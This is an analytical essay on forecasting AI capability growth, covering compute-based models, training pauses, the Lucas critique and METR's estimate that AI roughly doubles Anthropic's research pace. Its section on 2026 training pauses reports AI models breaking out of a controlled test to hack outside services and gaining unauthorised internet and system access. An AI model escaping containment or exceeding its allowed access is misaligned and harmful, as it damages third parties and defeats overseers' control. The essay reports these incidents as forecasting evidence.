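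growth rate of h = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

The second equation describes algorithmic progress. It is Jones's equation for the production of ideas, with experimental compute E (the compute that developers use to try out new methods) in place of researchers:

dA/dt = a·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here a, β and λ are positive constants. As in Jones's model, steady progress requires a growing input. The growth rate of A is a·E^λ/A^β, which stays constant only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that

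growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress settles at this rate within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then

growth rate of h = γ(1 + λ/β)·g

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the formula, if λ and β were constant, γ must have been constant too, so F must have been a power law over that period. γ might still change as models get larger, but if F remains a power law, the factors multiplying g combine into a single constant c, and horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

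Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, while the horizon doubles every seven. If the growth rate of compute halves, compute grows twofold a year, because ln 2 is half of ln 4. Compute then doubles every 12 months and the horizon every 14. Going from a four-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 5.4 doublings, or 3.1 years at the old rate and 6.3 at the new one.

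Two smooth trends aren't enough to establish that one causes the other, as with falling costs and rising production, so Whitfill and colleagues tried a more direct test using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so C varies while A stays fixed. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for how the developers had balanced model size against training data.

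The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two families and most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The same calculation gives algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the relative contributions of compute and algorithms are poorly known.

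### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

The model needs a future path for compute to make a forecast. Whitfill and colleagues chose OpenAI's because OpenAI had the longest record of both horizons and compute. They reconstructed its research spending since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added the company's projections to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

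The first model to complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a fifth of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due at the start of 2029 arrives at the start of 2033, four years late. One that was due nine months after that, in October 2029, arrives in October 2036, seven years late.

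Whitfill and colleagues tried two changes to the model. If γ falls as compute rises, which fits the two model families slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. If human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress and their number keeps growing, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The conclusion is more sensitive to the shape of F than to the role of human labour.

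The main model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Research labour, whether human or AI, isn't an input, so adding more of it can't speed up progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins, if it ever does. The model also leaves out discoveries that don't depend on the scale of experiments.

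Horizons have already grown faster than forecast. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's in August 2025, they would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028, even without a slowdown in compute growth. GPT-6 Astra reached that length in September 2026, though on METR's newer suite. No public evidence suggests that compute growth doubled to match this pace, so c was larger than the long record implied.

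The exponential growth rate of time horizons could still be proportional to that of training compute, with a larger constant c. If compute is growing fivefold a year while horizons double every 3.6 months, a fall in compute growth to 2.5-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time to 6.3 months. If the older seven-month trend is the right starting point, the same fall would lengthen the doubling time to about 12 months.

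### Progress with a tenth of the compute

A law or treaty might cut a company's compute outright, not just slow its growth. The proportionality rule is a poor guide to that case because it describes where growth rates settle after a long adjustment. If compute stops growing, the rule implies that the horizon eventually stops growing too. But under the model's second equation, algorithms keep improving for years at a falling rate. If that rate is G when the freeze begins, it is G/(1 + βGt) after t years. With β = 1 and algorithms initially improving 3.5-fold a year, they still improve 1.4-fold a year two years later.

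To study a sudden cut, a forecaster has to separate what a company has accumulated from what it adds each year. Let X be the effective compute accumulated in the company's best model, T the number of operations it spends on training each year, and A the quality of its algorithms as before. Then

dX/dt = A·T

Progress is the growth rate of X, or A·T/X. If the company loses nine-tenths of its compute, T falls tenfold and progress immediately falls tenfold too. X doesn't fall, because the company still has its trained model. Progress then partly recovers because A keeps rising while X grows slowly. The recovery ends when X is growing as fast as A. Some forecasting models instead multiply the total of past training compute by A. They either remove nine-tenths of the existing model's capability immediately, which overstates the slowdown, or apply each new algorithm to training runs that finished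 years ago, which understates it.

The lasting slowdown can be calculated. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor ρ, and let N be the factor by which progress is slower at any given level of capability. With a tenth of the hardware, the smaller project can reach that level only with better algorithms, by a factor of 10/N. Better algorithms are harder to improve further, by a factor of (10/N)^β. Together,

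N = ρ·(10/N)^β

If ρ is 2.5, progress is five times slower when β is 1 and 6.3 times slower when β is 2. The slowdown is only 2.5-fold, equal to the loss of research effort, if algorithms never get harder to improve, and it approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder very quickly.

In July 2026, simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The AI Futures Model replaced the one behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). The baseline is a company whose compute stays at its present level, so the slowdown relative to today's trend of growing compute would be larger. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The simulations also treat training as one continuous run, so they understate the delay for a company that had to train a new model from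 scratch with a tenth of its hardware.

When a restriction starts also matters a great deal. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the AI Futures Model forecasts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it by only about a year, because by then the company has most of the compute it needs.

### When reinforcement learning stops gaining share

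Capability progress could also slow while total compute grows as fast as ever. If developers sped up progress after 2024 by moving compute into reinforcement learning, the faster trend will end once reinforcement learning's share of compute can't rise much further.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such a shift raises c for a few years because each increase in total compute comes with a change in how developers use it. Someone who estimates c from those years alone will overestimate the gains from later compute. When the shift ends, the slope returns to its earlier value, but from a higher starting point.

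In 2025, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the whole gain to amount to less than a year of progress on the older trend. The commenter's reason was that Grok 4 already used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The gain turned out to be larger. By September 2026, the longest horizon was about eight times what the 207-day trend would have given, which is three doublings, or 20 months of progress at the old rate.

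The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and compares three possible futures. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| What happens next | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| Older trend returns | 6.8 months | November 2027 | November 2029 |
| Older trend returns and compute growth halves | 13.6 months | January 2029 | Early 2033 |

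In the last row the two slowdowns multiply, making the doubling time almost four times as long as today's. Halving compute growth at once is a sharper slowdown than the evidence supports for 2027, so the row is more useful as a warning about how the slowdowns combine than as a forecast.

The share argument's arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear that reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up. Another commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* noted that models without reasoning training had improved little between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of 5 minutes, and GPT-4o in May 2024, with a horizon of 9 minutes. The commenter thought the jump that followed could also reflect an undisclosed breakthrough. If a series of new methods produced the fast trend, it does not have to slow when reinforcement learning's share of compute can no longer grow, and its pace depends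 on how often researchers find another method. The reinforcement learning explanation would gain support if horizon growth slowed in 2027 while total training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

### Delays and lower slopes

A temporary pause delays progress by a fixed amount, whereas a permanent limit on growth lowers the rate of progress. If all progress stops for six weeks and then resumes at its old rate, every later milestone arrives six weeks late. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best horizon after the pause stays 23% shorter than it would have been.

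A limit that lowers the growth rate by 10% delays milestones very little at first. A milestone that was a year away arrives about six weeks late, the same as with the pause, but one that was five years away arrives almost seven months late. The pause therefore matters more than the limit for a forecast of the next few months, but even a small change in the growth rate matters more for one that runs to the 2030s.

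A six-week pause is also likely to delay progress by six weeks at most. While a company holds back a training run, its suppliers keep delivering chips and its researchers can keep testing ideas on a small scale. The later run can use the better hardware and methods, so the company may make up some of the lost time. However, the delay may be longer than the pause if staff have to rebuild systems before they can restart.

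A pause may delay the frontier less than it delays the company that pauses. If a rival is two weeks behind, a six-week pause by the leader delays the best available model by only two weeks, because the rival then takes the lead. A forecast for the whole industry should count the delay as the length of the pause or the leader's gap to its nearest rival, whichever is shorter.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on compute or automated research, which slow the growth of capability, from longer waits before public release, which don't. A release delay still affects a chart that plots models by release date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that his company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. At the recent rate, horizons double in less than four months, so during such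 a wait the best public horizon could be less than half the best private one. A constant four-month wait at every company wouldn't change the slope of the public trend, but waits that grew longer each year would slow it even if capability inside the companies kept growing at the same rate.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, which provides a first test of these distinctions.

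In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then let tasks resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

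OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences during the pause.

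Both pauses were short and partial, so each looks like a one-time delay of at most a few weeks. The new safeguards will last longer. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Even if that overhead applied to everything the company ran, it would reduce useful compute by a sixth. At fivefold growth a year, the company would make up the loss in about six weeks. A fixed percentage overhead therefore delays growth without changing its rate. If more capable models need proportionally more monitoring, the percentage will rise and the growth rate will fall too.

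Anthropic's first, narrower stop came in April, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs on which models practise, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff were producing environments faster than the company's systems could check them. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic also paused higher-risk environments for several weeks after incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. The April freeze may have saved some time later, since training on broken tasks wastes compute.

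In the longest delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (Amodei's announcement of 30 November, quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained a more capable model. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

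Outsiders can't check how much time Anthropic lost because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, though Anthropic had told investors in a filing of 26 October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. A capability chart from late 2026 couldn't show the effect either, since the models released that autumn were already trained. Any gap should appear in 2027, but the time between releases usually varies by much more than six weeks.

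Anthropic's other measure is more likely to change the slope because it recurs with every new frontier model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help create the next ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company builds a new model every 120 days, each with the same proportional gain, and makes no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 134 days and lowers the growth rate by 10%. A 60-day wait lowers it by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%.

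Those figures are upper limits, because researchers keep working with help from older models and the newest one may still do safety work. If most progress came to depend on the newest model's help, the loss would be closer to the limit. A rule that slows growth only a little in 2026 could therefore slow it considerably later, even if its wording didn't change.

### The Lucas critique

These measures pose a problem for any trend fitted to earlier years. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relation found in past data can fail once a government bases policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response. In the usual example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

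The capability record before 2026 comes from years when AI companies mostly trained the next model as soon as they could. That has started to change, partly because of the trend itself. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the improvement of AI capabilities, and his first reason was how fast they had been advancing since about the summer. If steeper growth makes developers or governments more cautious, it weakens one of the conditions that sustained the trend.

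The response could also push growth up. A chart of horizons that double every few months may convince investors to pay for more data centres and rivals to hurry. The critique is therefore a reason to distrust a fitted growth rate whenever the people whose decisions determine growth are reacting to that rate, but it doesn't predict a slowdown.

Some policies would change the shape of the growth curve as well as its rate. UA.News reports that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman responded to Amodei's essay by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. An effective cap of that kind would not affect growth until models approached the limit, and would then stop it. Forecasters could not tell from earlier growth rates when that would happen.

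Economists who accept Lucas's argument try to base forecasts on relationships that stay the same when policy changes. Whitfill and colleagues partly do this by separating the path of compute, which companies and governments choose, from the effect of compute on the horizon. If a government limits compute, the forecaster can update g. But c also depends on choices, such as how developers divide compute between experiments and training. A company under a compute limit would probably put more effort into getting results from the chips it has, so the slowdown might be smaller than an unchanged c implies.

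### Forecasts with conditions attached

Forecasters can also deal with changing behaviour by leaving it out of the forecast and saying so. They can estimate when a milestone would arrive if developers progressed as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate pause and no law slowing them. The estimate then depends on chips, money and research, which past trends help predict, and not on what a legislature will do.

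Kokotajlo and Lifland made a forecast of this general kind in April 2025. They assumed that an AI as good as the best human programmers would appear in March 2027 and that training compute would not increase after that. On those assumptions, their median estimate was that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with wide error margins. Someone who doubts the 2027 date can still use the estimated interval.

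A forecast conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible is useful only if that condition is precise. It is unclear whether progress in the second half of 2026 met it. OpenAI's pauses were deliberate, but a company whose models are breaking into other firms' systems may have no practical way to keep training them without better containment. If every security pause breaks the condition, the forecast can never be tested, but if none does, the forecast no longer excludes the behaviour it was meant to exclude.

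If a forecast assumes no slowdown, readers who want to know what will actually happen need to factor in the chance of one. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 at full speed and a 20% chance under a serious slowdown, and such a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

This calculation assumes that the chance of a slowdown doesn't depend on how fast AI would otherwise progress. Amodei's reasoning suggests that the two are linked, because rapid progress makes people want to slow down. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would always delay the milestone past that date. If a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 is 35%. If slowdowns happen only when AI would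 otherwise have reached the milestone by then, they remove 30 of the 50 percentage points, and the chance falls to 20%.

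## What happens when AI speeds up AI research

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, adding research labour can't speed up progress. But AI companies now use their own models for much of that labour, so a gain in capability can increase the labour available for the next one. Growth could then stay exponential, speed up or fade, depending on whether the models' contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

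### The feedback condition

A company trains a model that can write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Its researchers use many instances of it and get more done each month. Some of their findings improve the training methods, so the next model is more capable and contributes more to research than the last one.

Two things weaken this loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Experiments also need chips and time, so doubling the labour alone less than doubles the progress.

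The equation for algorithmic progress from the slowdown model can express both. Let A again be the quality of the algorithms, and replace experimental compute with research effort R:

growth rate of A = a·R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much progress extra effort yields, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. Now suppose that better algorithms produce models that raise research effort in proportion to A^k. Then

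growth rate of A = a·A^(λk − β)

Growth is exponential if λk equals β. It speeds up if λk is larger and fades if it is smaller. Put another way, each doubling of A multiplies research output by 2^(λk) and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. Here is one case of each kind, with a first doubling that takes 12 months:

| Outcome | Research output per doubling | Difficulty per doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time for five doublings |
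|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| Speeding up | ×1.5 | ×1.2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 3.4 years |
| Fading | ×1.2 | ×1.5 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | 8.2 years |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Some limit missing from the equation, such as the time an experiment takes, would have to stop the process before the five years were up.

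Exponential growth looks like a knife-edge here, but only because the example holds everything else fixed. If experimental compute E also grows at a constant rate g, so that R = E·A^k, a loop with λk below β settles at

growth rate of A = λg / (β − λk)

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Without help from AI (k = 0), algorithms improve 2.2-fold a year. With k = 1, they improve fivefold a year. The feedback loop doubles the exponential growth rate of A, even though that growth would still fade if compute stopped growing. Evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research is therefore consistent with either a faster exponential or a runaway process.

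### From faster coding to faster progress

When AI speeds up one part of AI research, overall progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithmic progress is perhaps 60–80% of all progress. The rest comes from more training compute and better data.

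For example, if engineering takes two-thirds of researchers' time, making it 1.6 times as fast raises their output 1.33-fold. With λ = 0.7, algorithms then improve 1.22 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress becomes about 1.16 times as fast.

Even if AI made engineering instant, researchers would still spend a third of their former time on everything else, so their output could at most triple, and overall progress would be 1.8 times as fast. To speed up progress further, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting surprising results. The loop may therefore be weak while people have to do some of the steps and become much stronger when AI can do the last of them.

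Counting code is a poor substitute for this calculation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's development work, and reports that staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This inference assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. In the example above, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress 1.4 times as fast.

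### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on a whole company's pace comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The work was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it had access to, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews.

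The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, so a faster rise in scores corresponds to a higher exponential growth rate for the horizon. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would now double every 3.7 months.

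After weighing the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The finding surprised some of them. Before the study, METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, some other input would have to grow enormously to produce one.

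METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers that number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace rose to 1.3, AI would have contributed 0.24 at the same share, which is close to older estimates of its effect.

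The 80% applies to October 2026, not to the whole period since the acceleration began. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the start of the faster trend is weak evidence for the feedback loop, and most of the case depends on what happened in 2026. Staff told METR that by then AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

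In the study, METR also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop capability progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result.

### Doubts about the factor of two

Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can examine the trend in the index but not the best evidence about its causes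 or about bottlenecks. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

The index also includes only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Research progress depends partly on judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and models did badly on METR's tests of judgement. If judgement is improving more slowly than performance on the graded tasks, the index exaggerates how much the feedback has strengthened. METR notes that the index may also err in the other direction, since it has at times understated the growth in models' practical effects.

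Much of the acceleration could come from a low starting rate. Bot Mutiny reports that the increase fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast its models were improving, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold, even though the later rate is the same. Across all the analyses METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

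The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The company finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a one-off jump with Mythos and that the rate didn't lastingly change. The internal models make that argument harder to defend, though a jump could still explain part of the rise, as in dprkay's replotting.

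Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5-fold or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7-fold. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer internal models. A strong loop would make the acceleration itself increase, but these figures don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 times the old rate in a few weeks. All three are estimates of a recent slope from overlapping sets of models, and METR's interval includes the two earlier figures.

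Staff estimates of their own productivity are the weakest part of the evidence. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the worked example, a 12-fold rise in researchers' output would make overall progress 4.3 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

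A more careful survey gave smaller numbers. METR (2026) found in May that technical workers reported a median increase to between 1.4 and 2 times the value of their work with AI, although they thought they were working three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

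### Capability growth without faster compute growth

If capability growth doubled at Anthropic while training compute grew no faster than before, the constant c that links the two in Whitfill and colleagues' model must have roughly doubled. A forecaster who had estimated c from the years before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration, even knowing exactly how much compute Anthropic would use.

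Most of the change must have come from algorithms in the broad sense, including better training methods and data. If algorithms provided 70% of the original pace and compute 30%, and the compute part stayed the same, algorithms had to improve 1.7/0.7, or 2.4, times as fast for the total to double. AI labour isn't the only possible explanation under the model, because Anthropic could have moved chips from other uses into experiments. Algorithmic progress in the model depends on experimental compute, and METR's public finding rules out only faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can't judge how far Anthropic did this because of the redactions.

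Algorithmic progress would still depend on compute if c doubled. In the formula for a weak loop, the growth rate of A is proportional to g, so halving the growth of experimental compute eventually halves algorithmic progress. AI researchers also run on chips, so a company with less hardware has fewer of them and can run fewer experiments. Algorithms can keep improving at the same pace without a growing supply of compute only if λk reaches β.

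A slowdown in compute growth could still take longer to affect progress. With the same 70/30 split, halving the growth of training compute at first removes only 0.15 from a total pace of 2, a fall of about 8%. The rest of the slowdown comes later, when slower growth in experimental compute and in the number of AI instances reduces algorithmic progress. Capability could therefore continue on its recent trend for some time after compute growth had weakened, and a forecaster could mistake this delay for evidence that capability doesn't depend on compute.

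METR's factor of two also gives a rough idea of the loop's strength. If AI caused all of the acceleration and the new pace had already settled, algorithms improving 2.4 times as fast would imply that λk is about 59% of β, which is a strong loop but well short of a self-sustaining one. Both conditions are uncertain. METR attributes part of the acceleration to other causes, which would make the loop weaker than this estimate, but the loop would be stronger if AI's effect is still building up. Further automation could also raise k.

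### Evidence for a weaker loop

Estimates from before the November study were mostly lower. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Such estimates start with AI's effect on individual tasks and reduce it at each step to account for bottlenecks, whereas METR measured how fast the finished models improved. METR's result is better evidence about Anthropic in late 2026 because it doesn't depend on guessing how much each kind of work contributes. The reasoning about bottlenecks is still sound, and it explains how individuals can speed up 12-fold while the company speeds up only twofold.

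Anthropic's assessments changed considerably over the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how the company's February case that automated research posed little risk relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the small sample and the framing of the survey questions. The survey now has little bearing on how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research.

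In April, Anthropic attributed the faster progress it had identified to human research done without meaningful help from the models of the time, according to a passage reposted by the forum user andsoitis. The November study doesn't contradict this account of the earlier acceleration, and METR also thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. But AI's share of the acceleration has grown since April, so the statement no longer describes Anthropic's position.

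By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but didn't show how close it was to 2. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

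The August report covered models up to 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The November findings therefore replace Anthropic's August figure as the best public estimate of the company's pace, although both draw on its data.

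Naam's case is harder to dismiss because it draws on real work inside AI companies, where models still fail at many short tasks. A model that fails so often can't replace a researcher, but it may still speed up one who can quickly spot good results and discard the failures. This is the kind of help Anthropic's staff described to METR. Naam's data are therefore good evidence that these companies are not close to running research without people, but weak evidence against the speed-up METR measured. The data also concern Google and OpenAI, whose pace METR's study did not assess.

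Anthropic's internal data on replacing researchers are more favourable to automation, but they come from tests, not everyday work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 is the newest of the three, but scores did not rise with every model, since Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

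Computer chips are an example of a weak feedback loop. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, so each generation helped with the next. But the industry kept needing more researchers to sustain Moore's law, so the help from computers did not outpace the rising difficulty. AI could differ because a model may propose designs as well as speed up calculation, but chips show that a feedback loop can operate for decades without runaway acceleration.

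### Superexponential growth in the AI Futures models

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has built acceleration into its models in two ways. AI can speed up the research that lengthens time horizons, as in the loop above. Horizons can also grow superexponentially even if the pace of research doesn't change, because longer tasks may stop being much harder than shorter ones.

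Todd explains the second idea by suggesting that a model that can plan and correct its errors well enough for a task of several weeks may need few new skills for one of several months. Each doubling of the horizon would then require less additional ability than the one before. On this view, even an infinite horizon can make sense for a model that stays as reliable as a person on tasks of any length.

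The group's 2025 timelines model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the time for n doublings is

60·(1 − 0.9^n) months

Ten doublings take 39 months, compared with 60 at a constant rate, and 20 take 53 months, compared with 120. After 60 months the horizon is infinite.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a long criticism of this model. One objection was that the curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Suppose the target seems to be ten doublings away, but the present horizon is really 64 times shorter, so the target is 16 doublings away. This correction delays the target by three years if every doubling takes six months, but by only ten months on the superexponential curve. The date depends mainly on the assumed length of the first doubling and on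 the 10% reduction, for which the record provided little direct evidence.

titotal also objected to the way the model added the research speed-up. If AI was already making research somewhat faster in 2025 and would make it faster still, the same formula implied that progress had been slower in earlier years. Run backwards, the model didn't fit METR's recorded horizons well. In addition, a widely shared graph presented as the group's forecast showed a curve that the model did not actually produce.

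These criticisms of the model were largely right, but they don't show that horizons will grow exponentially. Several curves fit the data, as later analyses of METR's record confirmed, and a poor justification for superexponential growth isn't evidence for exponential growth. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of titotal's points and corrected the model, but still thought superexponential growth was plausible.

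In December 2025, the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which ties horizons to effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality) instead of directly to calendar time. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less growth in effective compute than the last. A separate part of the model represents the feedback loop, in which AI coders and human researchers use experiments to improve algorithms, and the skill of choosing good experiments can also improve. Users can therefore keep the feedback loop without assuming that each doubling takes less growth than the last, or keep that assumption without the loop, which was difficult in the earlier model.

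In this model, freezing compute in 2027 causes a nine-year delay, which shows that the loop can't yet sustain itself at that point. The forecast thus relies on growing compute to reach automation, and feedback becomes the main source of acceleration only later.

METR's findings suggest that the early part of the loop may be stronger than such forecasts assumed. Zvi considers the measured pace several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on the share of its research that its models lead. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already leads. If researchers have kept the tasks that depend most on judgement, the share could rise quickly to a high level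 and then stall, with people as the bottleneck.

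## Whether to expect a trend to continue when its cause is unknown

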